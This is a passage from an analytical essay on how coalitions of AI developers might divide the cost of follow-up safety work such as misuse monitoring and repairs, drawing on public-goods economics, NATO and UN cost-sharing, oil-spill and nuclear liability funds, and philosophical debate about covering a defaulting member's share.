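Suppose two developers need a monitoring tool that costs $6 million and is worth $5 million to each of them, but only once it is complete. They take turns paying, and each turn of delay makes later benefits and payments count for a tenth less. When $0.5 million remains to be paid, the developer whose turn it is will pay, since waiting would cost it just as much. Its partner foresees this and leaves the last $0.5 million to it, but saves nothing overall because the extra turn of delay costs the partner $0.5 million as well.

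The same is true at every earlier step. A developer that starts the project therefore ends up no better off than if it had paid the full $6 million for a tool worth $5 million to it. Neither developer starts, although together they would gain $4 million from building the tool.

Admati and Perry found that a different payment rule removes the problem. Under a "subscription", members promise money and pay only if the promises cover the whole cost. The two developers could each promise $3 million and gain $2 million, and neither would risk paying for an unfinished tool. Deposits that members pay before an intervention use a similar idea.

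Gradual contributions can also succeed without such a rule. In Marx and Matthews (2000), *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, members can contribute any amount in any period, and they see the running total but not who gave what. They can come close to completing the project if they have a long time to contribute, value the project similarly, and are either patient or able to respond to one another quickly. Each member gives a little as long as the total is on schedule, and they all stop if it falls behind. Members can't take back money already spent, so their only threat is to withhold future contributions, which means they must keep something in reserve.

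Suppose the four developers adopt such a schedule, with one unit each per month for ten months and no chance to make up a missed unit. If one developer skips a unit, the others stop work. In the last month the others have no later work to withhold, so each developer saves $0.6 million by skipping its unit. All four can foresee this, so the threat to stop doesn't deter skipping in the ninth month either, then in the eighth, and so on back to the first. The schedule holds if each developer receives an extra benefit of at least $0.6 million when all 40 units are complete, for example because a regulator then lifts a restriction, since skipping the last unit would lose a developer at least as much as it saves.

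Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested this point in laboratory games. Players contributed more when they had several rounds than when they had one, but the increase didn't appear to depend on a bonus for completion or on whether players could respond to what others in their group had done. People may therefore give more over several rounds for reasons that the theory leaves out. Companies might not do the same, since their managers have to justify such spending to owners.

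The table sets out the assumptions that matter most for a coalition that plans to pay for its follow-up work in stages.

| Assumption | Success is more likely if | Failure is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| When members lose their money | They pay only once promises cover the full cost | Each payment is final as soon as they make it |
| Who can contribute | Everyone can, in every period | Members must wait for their turn |
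| Response to a shortfall | Members see it quickly and can stop | Members learn of it long afterwards |
| Time available | The period is long | The deadline is close |
| Reward for finishing | Completion brings a clear extra gain | Each unit brings the same small gain |
| Members' interests | All value the work about equally | Some value it far less than others |

Even the favourable conditions make success possible but do not guarantee it. In the four-developer schedule, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one developer cannot earn the completion benefit alone. *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* finds that groups whose members act separately abandon large projects that are worth completing, and take too long over those they do finish. In *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2022) describe groups that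 take turns being responsible for moving a project forward. Taking turns might be tolerable when writing a standard, but monitoring could lapse at each handover, and a single lapse would be enough for an attacker.

Members that contribute first also lose bargaining power over time. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that alliance treaties usually leave the division of costs open. A large country can threaten not to defend a small one that refuses to pay, but it loses that threat once it signs the treaty. A developer that supplies most of the money or expertise for an intervention is in the same position if it leaves the follow-up work to be discussed later, because its partners already have what they most needed from it.

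In the example, a developer that did all 10 units in the first month would be down $6 million, while each partner would be up $4 million. It would then have nothing more to offer in exchange for their work. If it did one unit and waited to see whether the others did the same, it would risk only $0.6 million.

Economists call the exposed developer's difficulty a hold-up problem. Once one party has invested, the other has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) examined investment in stages as a solution. They cite a type of American government contract that lets either side end the work after any stage. Public bodies have used it for passenger rail in Atlanta and for renovating affordable housing in Baltimore. Investing in stages suits retesting or maintaining a tool, because members can divide that work. It is less useful for an urgent repair, because half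 a repair may leave the system as vulnerable as before.

### Do large members carry the small ones?

So far the developers have been equal. When they are not, according to Olson and Zeckhauser, the member that values the common good most pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence, though Big Atlantis values it more. Big Atlantis buys defence until another unit is no longer worth the price. This also protects Little Atlantis, which then has more defence than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. In a fuller version of the model, free protection works like extra income and Little Atlantis spends part of that income on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays a disproportionate share.

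Suppose that one of the four developers has many more customers than the others and values each unit of follow-up work at $1.1 million, while the other three still value it at $0.4 million. The large developer does its 10 units and gains a net $1 million. The others do nothing and gain $4 million each. The large developer pays the whole cost but gets less than half of the benefit, and the group still does only 10 of the 40 units worth doing.

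Blomquist and colleagues raise a similar possibility for states. Great powers might form what Olson called a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They might, for instance, enforce AI safety standards that mainly serve their own interests. Blomquist and colleagues add that if each power decides separately, competition between them could intensify and undo part of the benefit.

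Olson and Zeckhauser tested their argument on 14 members of the NATO military alliance. In 1964, defence took 9.0 per cent of national product in the United States, 5.5 per cent in Germany, 3.7 per cent in Belgium and 1.7 per cent in Luxembourg. They ranked the countries by the size of their economies and by the share they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was statistically significant, and the 1960 correlation was higher, at 0.635. Differences in income per head did not explain why larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence.

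The pattern reversed for NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, where members split the cost of each addition by agreed percentages instead of each paying for whatever it chose to provide. Larger economies tended to spend a smaller share of their income on this infrastructure (a correlation of −0.538). The theory predicts a change of this kind. If the four equal developers split the cost of every unit, each would pay $0.25 million for something worth $0.4 million to it, so all of them would want the full 40 units. However, the smaller countries also had other reasons to pay, since many of them hosted the facilities, eventually owned them, and earned foreign currency from their construction.

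An agreed formula doesn't guarantee payment either. The United Nations assesses its members' contributions, and Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1961 larger economies tended to pay a larger share of their assessments, sometimes more than the full amount. The correlation was 0.404 across 97 countries.

Later research has weakened the claim about size. Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, found that the model had lost its predictive power by the 1970s, and suggested looking at members' incentives beyond those that come from the size of their economies. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, object to the usual tests of the theory because large countries have wider military interests and might spend more even if no ally were free-riding. They instead look at how small members' spending grows as the largest ally's spending changes. The website PoliSciData,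 in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, summarises a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to the summary, earlier tests left little reliable evidence of free-riding by small members, and the new data challenge the theory.

Military spending may also be the wrong measure of what a member gives. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that states in the Cold War did not free-ride as a first resort. He writes that if European allies appear to free-ride now, it is because they struck a bargain with the United States not to acquire nuclear weapons. Likewise, an AI developer that pays little into a common fund might be mistaken for a free-rider even though it has accepted a costly pause or opened its models to outside testers.

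Zeckhauser, looking back on the theory, maintains that its central finding has held in many settings. His example is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts in output to keep the price high. OPEC resembles a group of AI developers more closely than NATO does, because its members compete to sell the same product. But one example is weaker evidence than a test across many groups. The four-developer result is more reliable than the prediction about size, because equal members can also do too little.

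It is also unclear which AI developer would count as large. The one with the highest revenue may have the most to lose from a public scandal, while a smaller company that sells to hospitals may care more about a particular fault. A coalition's richest member could therefore value a task too little to cover any shortfall, even if the coalition expects it to.

### When do private benefits get the work done?

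A member that does follow-up work often gains something its partners do not share. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised this in military spending. Portugal raised forces for a national aim, suppressing the independence movement in Angola, but those forces could also strengthen NATO. Of the 14 members, Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share of it on defence.

If *p* is the private benefit from a unit of work, a member will do the work when *v + p* is at least *c*. In the four-developer example, a private benefit of $0.6 million per unit would be enough. An AI developer could plausibly gain that much from retesting its own model, because customers may not return until they see the results. It could plausibly gain as much from watching for misuse of its own product, which also teaches its staff about attackers. Public credit can also be a private benefit if customers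 or officials value it.

This reply is much weaker for tasks that mainly help someone else. Maintaining a testing tool that every competitor uses brings a developer few extra customers. Compensating an outside company for damaged servers may improve a developer's reputation or prevent a lawsuit, but if neither matters much, the developer saves money by refusing. Searching old records for attacks on a rival's model could harm the company doing the search if the findings help the rival recover faster.

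Rivalry raises the private benefit that a member needs to justify doing the work. Suppose that a developer counts every dollar its competitors gain as a loss of 20 cents to itself. A unit of work gives the other three developers a total of $1.2 million, which the first developer counts as a loss of $0.24 million. The unit is then worth only $0.16 million to it, so it would need a private benefit of $0.84 million instead of $0.6 million. Military allies usually lack this problem, because a stronger ally makes them safer. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly noted that firms in a concentrated industry can gain from a competitor's bankruptcy, while an alliance generally loses when a member leaves.

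They also reached a conclusion they called paradoxical, that suspicion among allies need not make an alliance less effective. Each ally may build larger forces for its own purposes, though the allies will coordinate those forces less well. Distrustful AI developers might similarly spend more on monitoring than friendly ones would. But each might build a separate system, look only for threats to its own products and keep the results to itself. The extra spending would then do little for users of the other developers' models.

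### When can members punish a free-rider?

Companies that expect to work together again have another reason to do their share. Suppose that the four developers each do one unit a month with no fixed end date, and that they all stop for good once anyone shirks. A developer that keeps working gains $0.6 million a month. If it shirks, it gains $1.2 million in the first month, from its partners' three units, and nothing after that. It does better to keep working if the chance that the arrangement survives from each month to the next is at least one half. In the earlier symbols, the chance must be at least

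*(c − v) / ((n − 1)v)*.

That condition looks easy to satisfy because it assumes that the others discover the shirking within a month. If discovery takes a year, the free-rider collects $1.2 million a month for twelve months. The arrangement must then have at least an even chance of lasting the year, which requires about a 94 per cent chance of surviving each month. Members can see fairly soon whether a partner has published its test results, but they may not learn for a long time that it has assigned only two people to a monitoring job that needs ten.

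Members must also be willing to carry out the punishment. If three developers stop monitoring because the fourth has shirked, they put their own users and many uninvolved people at risk. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, notes that small groups can instead use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties aimed at particular members. A coalition could deny a free-rider early access to shared research or a vote on new standards. Withholding warnings about a vulnerability would be harsher but dangerous, because attackers could then use the free-rider's model against everyone.

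Punishment is in one respect more credible among rival firms than among military allies. An alliance hesitates to expel a member that might fall to the common enemy, whereas an AI developer may be content to see a competitor lose business. For the same reason, a developer might falsely accuse a competitor of shirking or exaggerate a small lapse. Members therefore need a trusted way to check who did what, especially if they can see only the total contribution, as in Marx and Matthews' model.

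Repeated dealings are most likely to get developers to do their share when there are only a few of them and they expect to stay in business, deal with similar incidents often and can check one another's work. It helps that leading AI developers are few and meet regularly, but they might not expect the present balance among them to last. A developer that believes it will soon have a decisive lead has little reason to fear losing its partners' help, and one that is close to bankruptcy or a takeover may not be there to receive it. Serious incidents may also be so rare, or so unlike one another, that a developer that shirks after one doubts its partners will ever have a chance to retaliate.

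## How can the costs be divided, and who steps in when a member defaults?

Members willing to pay their share still have to agree on its size. They can pay equal amounts, or in proportion to their means, their part in causing the danger, or what they gain from the work. A fifth rule, the Shapley value, charges each member the average cost it adds to the joint work. In the invented example below, one developer's bill is nine times as high under one rule as under another.

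### Three developers and one monitoring service

Suppose developers A, B and C want a service that watches for misuse of their models. A service for A alone would cost $3 million, and one for B would cost $6 million. One for C would cost $12 million, because C releases models that anyone can run on their own computers, where misuse is harder to detect. A service built for B can also cover A at no extra cost, and one built for C can cover all three. The developers would therefore pay $21 million for three separate services but $12 million for a shared one, saving $9 million.

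The other rules need more facts. A earns 60 per cent of the three developers' combined revenue, B earns 30 per cent and C earns 10 per cent. The shared service is worth $5 million to A, $10 million to B and $15 million to C. The service follows an incident for which investigators hold A three-quarters responsible and B one-quarter.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4m | $4m | $4m |
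| Ability to pay (revenue) | $7.2m | $3.6m | $1.2m |
| Responsibility for the harm | $9m | $3m | $0 |
| Benefit received | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| Shapley value | $1m | $2.5m | $8.5m |
| *For comparison: a separate service* | *$3m* | *$6m* | *$12m* |

The first three rows are simple divisions of $12 million. Under the benefit rule, each developer pays 40 per cent of its own gain, because the service's $12 million cost is 40 per cent of its $30 million total value.

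The Shapley value takes more steps to calculate. It is the average of what a developer would pay across all six orders in which the three could join, if each paid whatever its arrival added to the cost. If A joins first, it pays $3 million. B then pays the $3 million it adds, and C pays the last $6 million. If C joins first, it pays the full $12 million and the others pay nothing. The rule averages over all six orders because there is no reason to favor one.

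| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $3m | $3m | $6m |
| A, C, B | $3m | $0 | $9m |
| B, A, C | $0 | $6m | $6m |
| B, C, A | $0 | $6m | $6m |
| C, A, B | $0 | $0 | $12m |
| C, B, A | $0 | $0 | $12m |
| **Average** | **$1m** | **$2.5m** | **$8.5m** |

A shortcut gives the same result here. All three developers need the first $3 million of service, so each pays $1 million. Only B and C need the next $3 million, so they pay $1.5 million each. Only C needs the last $6 million, so C pays all of it.

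The rules divide the costs differently because A is the richest developer but the cheapest to monitor, while C is the poorest and the most expensive. If A had been both the richest and the most expensive to monitor, revenue and the Shapley value would both have assigned A the largest share. The choice of rule matters most in a coalition where the richest member, the member most to blame and the member most expensive to monitor are different.

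The choice of rule can also decide whether the coalition survives. Under the revenue rule, A pays $7.2 million, although it could buy its own service for $3 million. If A leaves, B and C must split the $12 million in the ratio 30:10, with B paying $9 million and C $3 million. B could buy its own service for $6 million, so it leaves too, and the three end up spending $21 million in total. A would also pay more under equal shares than for its own service. Only the benefit rule and the Shapley value charge every developer less than it would pay alone.

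### How do the rules work in practice?

**Equal shares** are easy to calculate and leave little to argue about. The US nuclear industry uses them for accidents too large for one plant's insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance for damage to the public. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of up to about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, says the cost is divided equally among all reactors of 100 megawatts or more. If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, private insurance would cover the first $500 million and the owners would pay the other $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million per reactor.

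Owners would pay a very large bill over several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), named after the law that created the scheme, gives a limit of $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years, and victims might have to wait. Owners have never had to pay because, according to the Congressional Research Service, no accident has exceeded the first layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million.

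The main objection to equal shares is that they ignore differences between members. A careful reactor owner pays as much per reactor as the owner whose plant failed. Reactors are similar enough to serve as a unit for dividing costs, but AI has no such unit. Charging each company the same amount would make a start-up owe as much as Google, while charging per model would let a developer with two models halve its bill by merging them.

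Dividing costs by **ability to pay** limits hardship and lets poor members join. The United Nations does this for its regular budget. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) starts from each country's national income, averaged over three and six years, and then makes allowances for debt and for low income per head. If a country's income per head is half the world average, the UN reduces the income it counts by 40 per cent, which is 80 per cent of the 50 per cent shortfall. India therefore pays 1.106 per cent of the budget and Canada pays 2.543 per cent, although India has the larger economy.

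The scale also sets a minimum share of 0.001 per cent, a maximum of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries, and a maximum of 22 per cent for any country. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the United States stays at the 22 per cent ceiling from 2025 to 2027, while China's share rises by 4.75 percentage points to 20.004 per cent. A ceiling reduces the organisation's dependence on one member, but the others must cover what the richest member would otherwise have paid.

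The UN bases its peacekeeping charges on power as well as income. In 2025, the five permanent members of the Security Council, who can each veto a mission, pay about 19 per cent more than their regular rates, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. This raises their combined share from about 52 to 62 per cent. An AI coalition could likewise charge more to members that can veto its decisions.

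NATO also starts from national income when it divides its common budget, which pays for its headquarters, command systems and some shared bases. According to Full Fact's *How much does the US contribute to NATO?*, the budget is about €5.3 billion for 2026, and the United States and Germany each pay 14.9 per cent. The American economy is several times the size of Germany's, so income alone does not determine the shares. *NATO's direct funding arrangements*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that members agreed in 2019 to cut the American share from about 22 to 16 per cent after the US pressed for fairer burden-sharing.

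A disputed percentage matters more as the budget grows. NATO (2026) announced in July that members had agreed on funding ceilings for 2027, and E&E News' *NATO seals €27B overhaul of Cold War-era fuel network* reports a total of up to €6.5 billion. One percentage point would cost a member up to €65 million in 2027, compared with €53 million in 2026.

The main objection to charging members by their ability to pay is that a rich member may neither have caused the problem nor gain much from solving it. Ability to pay is also hard to define for AI developers. A fast-growing developer can have high revenue and still lose money, and Google's AI unit belongs to a company that earns most of its income from advertising. Members would have to agree on whether to count revenue, profit or cash, and whether to include the parent company's finances.

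**Responsibility for the harm** gives developers a reason to take care. Under this principle, OpenAI would pay for the Hugging Face breach. At a reception in December 2026, King Charles III presented principles for AI under which developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National reports. Executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended. The principles are not meant to shape regulation, and the quoted phrase does not specify who would judge what a developer should have foreseen.

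International law on oil spills settles such questions in advance. The IOPC Funds (2025), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, explain that a shipowner must pay for damage even if it was not at fault, must carry insurance, and can normally limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's size. This spares victims a long dispute over negligence. It works less well when nobody can find the responsible shipowner or the shipowner has no money, and IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns of the risk from uninsured ships. The rule also does not cover a danger that nobody caused, such as the old weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic found.

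**Benefit received** is the basis for the next layer of oil-spill compensation. When the shipowner's payment isn't enough, companies that receive oil by sea pay the rest, up to a limit, because they profit from the trade that creates the risk. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes in a year in a member state contributes. For the general fund, the members decided to raise £8 million by March 2026. They divided this by the 1.445 billion tonnes of oil that companies received in 2024, which gives about 0.55 pence per tonne (IOPC Funds, 2025). A company that received 10 million tonnes owed about £55,000.

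Large spills have separate accounts. For the 2024 *Marine Honour* spill in Singapore, oil receivers had to pay another £15 million by the same date, or about 1.04 pence per tonne. Contributors get back any money left in an account after all claims and expenses are paid. After the 1999 *Erika* spill off France, they paid in £118 million and got £51.2 million back. An AI coalition could use the same method when it doesn't know how much a repair will cost. Members would pay a cautious estimate and later recover any surplus in proportion to their payments.

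Tonnage is a rough measure of benefit. Companies in 38 member states reported receiving no oil that counted in 2024, so they owed nothing to the general fund, though the scheme also protects those states' coasts. A supplementary fund for very large spills corrects for this by treating every member state as if it had received at least one million tonnes. The split between shipowners and oil receivers can also become uneven. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes an agreement to restore the balance if a review finds that either side has borne more than 60 per cent of the cost of claims.

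An AI coalition would find benefits harder to measure than tonnes of oil. In the monitoring example, suppose C claims the service is worth only $5 million to it, instead of $15 million. The total value then appears to be $20 million, so each developer pays 60 per cent of its stated gain. C's bill falls from $6 million to $3 million, while A's rises from $2 million to $3 million and B's from $4 million to $6 million. The oil funds also lack some of the information they need, as 30 member states had failed to submit reports on time by the end of 2025. The funds' director can send bills based on estimates from other sources, but no outsider could estimate as easily what a developer gains from monitoring.

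**The Shapley value** charges members for the costs that their inclusion adds. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, members who add the same costs pay the same, a member who never adds any cost pays nothing, and each member's shares of two separate tasks add up to its share of both together. Stephen Littlechild and G. F. Thompson used it in 1977 to calculate landing fees for Birmingham airport in England. Their problem resembled the monitoring example because a runway long enough for the largest aircraft can also serve smaller ones.

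None of the international schemes described here uses the Shapley value, perhaps partly because it requires so much information. Calculating it takes a cost estimate for every possible group of members, or 1,023 estimates for a coalition of ten. It also does not account for whether a member can pay. C would owe 71 per cent of the bill but has only one-tenth of the three developers' revenue. If C cannot afford its share, it will stay out of the coalition, and the models that most need monitoring will not be monitored.

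A member's share can depend heavily on which rule is used. India pays 1.106 per cent of the UN's regular budget, but companies there received 17.27 per cent of the oil that counted towards spill fund contributions in 2024. The United States pays 22 per cent at the UN and 14.9 per cent at NATO, and is an observer rather than a member of the spill fund. A member that objects to one formula may therefore be objecting to the result rather than to sharing costs.

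Combining rules in layers, as the oil and nuclear schemes do, may be easiest for AI follow-up work. The developer that caused an incident would pay first, up to an insurable limit. The other members would split the remainder in proportion to revenue, with a ceiling for the largest developer and a small minimum for everyone else. Members could reserve the Shapley value for shared services whose costs they can estimate, perhaps with a discount for a developer like C.

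### What is a contribution in kind worth?

The rules so far assume that members pay in money, but AI developers may prefer to offer staff, computing credits or free use of their models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses how countries could share the gains from AI, and treats resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money as separate options. The distinction also matters for dividing costs, because a dollar's worth of one cannot always replace a dollar's worth of another.

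Suppose the three developers split the cost of the monitoring service equally, at $4 million each. A and C pay in cash, while B provides credits for its models worth $4 million at list price. The contributions nominally total $12 million, but the service would otherwise have spent only $2 million on this kind of computing, and it cannot pay its analysts in credits. B's credits are therefore worth $2 million to the service, which leaves it $2 million short.

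The gift may cost B even less than that. The list price has to cover past training, sales staff and profit as well as the electricity and machines that answer each request. B has already paid for the training and doesn't need sales staff for a gift. If its computers would otherwise stand idle, B pays only for the extra electricity and wear, which might come to $1 million. B pays nothing for credits that the service never uses.

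List price is closer to the true cost when B has no spare capacity, because each donated hour replaces one that a customer would have bought. Salaries can understate what a developer gives up by lending staff. If a developer lends its best security engineer for six months, the work she leaves behind is delayed. A developer that lends someone it can easily spare gives up much less, though the two salaries may be equal.

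The coalition can avoid much of this trouble by crediting each gift at the price the coalition would otherwise have paid, up to the amount it needs. B would then get credit for $2 million and owe another $2 million in cash. This method fails when nobody else sells the same thing. For example, only B can give investigators access to its unreleased models or internal records, so that access has no market price. It would be simpler to make such access a condition of membership and leave it out of the bill.

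Gifts in kind can also give the donor influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful actors could use sharing to pressure weaker ones. A monitoring team that relies on B's credits might similarly hesitate to publish a report on B's failures, especially if B can withdraw the credits at any time.

NATO members have argued for decades about what should count as a contribution. The United States pays 14.9 per cent of the common budget, but it accounted for about 60 per cent of what all members spent on defence in 2025, Full Fact reports. The larger figure also reflects America's wider military interests, while the smaller one leaves out forces that protect its allies. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department, said in 2026 that American dues to NATO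 would depend on whether other countries met their defence spending targets.

A similar question arose over aid to Ukraine. In 2026, NATO's secretary general proposed basing each country's aid on the size of its economy. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that France and Britain resisted the proposal and that some members wanted credit for what they already contributed to a €90 billion European loan package. AI developers would probably want credit for safety work they had already done. They are less likely to quarrel if they decide before an incident which past spending counts.

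### Who owes the follow-up work?

Members can divide the costs only if they know which work is theirs. After an intervention, at least three parties could have a duty to do the follow-up work: the one that caused the danger, those that intervened, and those best able to help. Philosophers ask much the same question about who should rebuild a country after a war.

In *Jus Post Bellum and the Responsibility to Rebuild* (*jus post bellum* means justice after war), Pattison (2015) criticises what he calls the Belligerents Rebuild Thesis. According to this thesis, the duty to rebuild belongs to those who fought, whether they were unjust aggressors, just defenders or outsiders who intervened to protect civilians. Pattison argues instead that all states share the duty and should assign it mainly according to ability. In Opinio Juris' *Jus Post Bellum Symposium* (2014), he asks whether rebuilding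 Iraq was a task only for the United States and Britain, which fought the war, or also for France and Germany, which did not.

Aggressors and rescuers are in different positions, even though both must help rebuild under the thesis. Making a developer pay when its agents damage a hospital's records encourages developers to be careful. But a developer that helps contain those agents prevents a larger loss, and if it must also pay for the repairs, it may decide not to help the next time.

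This would happen in the intervention described earlier if taking part also made each developer liable for $4 million of follow-up work, which it could avoid by staying away. Without that liability, each of the four developers pays $2 million to avoid a $5 million loss, so each gains $3 million. With it, each would have to spend $6 million to avoid the same loss. None would take part, and the victims would get no help, even though the duty was meant to protect them.

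There are still good reasons to ask interveners to contribute. They know what they did and may already have access to the damaged systems. They may also have caused damage themselves, for instance by cutting off a network that hospitals depended on. If interveners never had to pay, they would have less reason to choose the gentler of two methods. It seems fair to charge them for harm that a careful intervention would have avoided, but not for the original danger.

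Ability is the most useful guide to who should do the work, because victims need help from someone who can provide it. It is a less convincing rule for who should pay. If the most capable developer always paid, careless developers would save money and competent ones would have a reason to hide their competence. Pattison writes "primarily", which leaves room for other considerations. He is also writing about states, which, unlike companies, can raise taxes to pay for rebuilding.

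The coalition can decide who does the work separately from who pays for it. Suppose that restoring a hospital's records costs $10 million. A cloud company that had nothing to do with the incident does the work because it can do it fastest. The developer that caused the damage pays $4 million, the full amount of its insurance. Those who intervened pay $1 million for damage they could have avoided. The coalition's members share the remaining $5 million in proportion to their revenue. The hospital gets its records back without waiting for these payments to be settled.

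Pattison also denies that justice after a war affects whether the war was justified. If the same holds for AI, a coalition could be right to shut down a dangerous system even if nobody had yet agreed to do the repairs. This is plausible in an emergency, when people could die while the coalition waits for an agreement. It is less plausible when members have time to reach one and can foresee that a shutdown without repairs would leave users worse off than the danger itself.

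### Must the others pay more when one member leaves?

Suppose four developers owe $12 million of follow-up work to hospitals harmed by an AI incident, and each one's fair share is $3 million. One developer then leaves without paying. The other three can stop at $3 million each, leaving a quarter of the cost unpaid, or they can pay $4 million each, which philosophers call "taking up the slack."

The case for stopping at $3 million has four steps:

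1. The four developers together owe the hospitals the work.
2. Each developer's part of that duty is its fair share, meaning what it would owe if everyone paid.
3. D's refusal does not enlarge the parts of the others.
4. A developer that has paid its fair share therefore owes the hospitals nothing more.

Most of the dispute concerns the third step and what follows from it. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that the demands on people who do their part should not grow because others fail to do theirs. David Miller, in "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011), argues that the primary responsibility for the missing share remains with the one who refused. On both views, A, B and C may pay more if they wish, but nobody can demand it of them.

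Anja Karnein, in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014), agrees that it is unfair to ask the others for more and that D remains responsible for its share. But she denies that the fourth step always follows, because she separates what A, B and C owe the hospitals from how the four developers treat one another. D has wronged its partners, but the hospitals did nothing to lose their claim. The disagreement is over whether unfairness among those who owe a duty can cancel what they owe to someone else.

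In *The weight of fairness*, Bajaj (2019) says the most prominent view is that nobody ever has to take up the slack, meaning do the share of someone who defaults. But Bajaj notes that in many cases this would show callous disregard for people in dire need. In a standard example, two passers-by see two drowning children, and one passer-by walks away. Few people would say that the other may rescue only one child when saving the second would be easy. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that people must take up the slack, but holds that those who refuse to do their own share commit two wrongs, failing the people in need and dumping their burden on whoever replaces them.

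How much the extra million dollars achieves depends on the task.

| Follow-up work costing $12m | A, B and C pay $3m each | A, B and C pay $4m each |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for 12 hospitals that lost $1m each | Nine receive everything and three nothing, or all receive 75 per cent | All receive everything |
| A repair that works only when complete | They spend $9m and nobody is safer | The repair works |
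| A year of monitoring at $1m a month | It stops after nine months | It lasts the full year |

The repair is the hardest case for the fair-share view. A partial repair is useless, so if A, B and C each pay only what the view requires, they waste $9 million. If they pay nothing for that reason, one developer's default has released all four from their duty. Karnein's conclusion is more convincing here, because an extra $1 million each would avoid both results and the hospitals had no say in any of this.

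The fair-share view is stronger when the work benefits only the members. Suppose the four had agreed to maintain a testing tool that no one else used. If D left, no outsider would have a claim, so Karnein's argument would not apply. A, B and C could pay more, use a cheaper tool or give it up.

It also matters why D left. If D went bankrupt, it cannot pay, so it has not refused to do its part. A defender of fair shares could then say that only three developers are able to pay, and that each one's fair share has been $4 million since the bankruptcy. The two sides would agree on the amount and disagree only about cases in which D could have paid.

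A duty to do more also needs a limit. If C leaves after D, A and B face $6 million each, and if B leaves as well, A faces the whole $12 million. The danger is greater when members know in advance that the others will cover for them, because each can then save money by leaving early. Defenders of fair shares avoid this problem, but they let the victims bear the loss. A coalition could instead cap the increase in each member's share at, say, a third, which would cover the loss of one developer out of four. It could also require the members that step in to pay first and recover the money from the defaulter afterwards, so the dispute doesn't delay the work.

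### Who covers the missing share in existing schemes?

Some schemes spread a missing member's share among the rest, so the budget is fully allocated on paper. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to protect nature, bills member countries using the UN scale. The United States has never joined, so the others have to cover its 22 per cent. The Convention's *Contribution table for the General Trust Fund for the Convention, 2025–2026* (2025) shows Algeria's rate rising from 0.087 to 0.113 per cent, an increase of about 30 per cent.

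The US nuclear scheme protects the owners who pay, because the U.S. Code limits each owner's charge to its pro rata share of the claims and costs. If an owner does not pay, the regulator can pay with public money under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Indemnity agreements and liens*, and the government then has a legal claim on all of the owner's property. If the owner can afford to repay the money but fails to do so within 120 days, the regulator moves to suspend its licence for 30 days and may end it. Owners thus have the protection that Murphy and Miller would give them, without leaving victims unpaid. When damage exceeds the whole pool, Congress decides whether to provide more.

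The oil-spill funds make it difficult to escape a bill by leaving. After a large spill, they charge companies in every state that was a member on the day of the spill, based on how much oil each company received in the year before it. Those companies still owe the money if their state later withdraws. If a state's companies fall two years behind on their payments, or the state fails to report for two years, the funds delay paying that government's own claims for spill costs. Fishermen and hotel owners in the same country can still receive compensation.

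An AI coalition could copy the oil funds' cut-off date in an ordinary contract. Each developer that was a member on the day of an incident would owe its share of the follow-up work, even if it left the next day. The nuclear scheme would be harder to copy because a group of companies cannot seize a defaulting member's property or suspend its licence. The coalition would need a government willing to pay the member's share first and collect the debt later.

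## What happened after military coalitions finished the first phase?

Governments can tax and borrow, so a military coalition is less likely than a group of companies to leave follow-up work undone because a member runs out of money. But the coalitions that fought in the Gulf in 1991, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Libya in 2011 all left important work unfinished. The table compares them with the coalition in Bosnia, which provided far more troops and aid per inhabitant in the early years.

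| Operation | Who bore the cost of the intervention | Follow-up work agreed beforehand | Who did the follow-up work | What they left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | Allies repaid most of the extra American costs | Almost none inside Iraq | UN inspectors, and American, British and (at first) French aircrews | Checking that Iraq had disarmed |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | Each state paid for its own forces | None before the invasion; in 2002, one lead nation for each of five tasks | Mainly the United States | Building an army and police that could last, and curbing opium |
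| Libya, 2011 | Each state paid for its own forces | A stabilisation plan, drawn up during the bombing | Small UN and national teams | Disarming militias and securing weapons |
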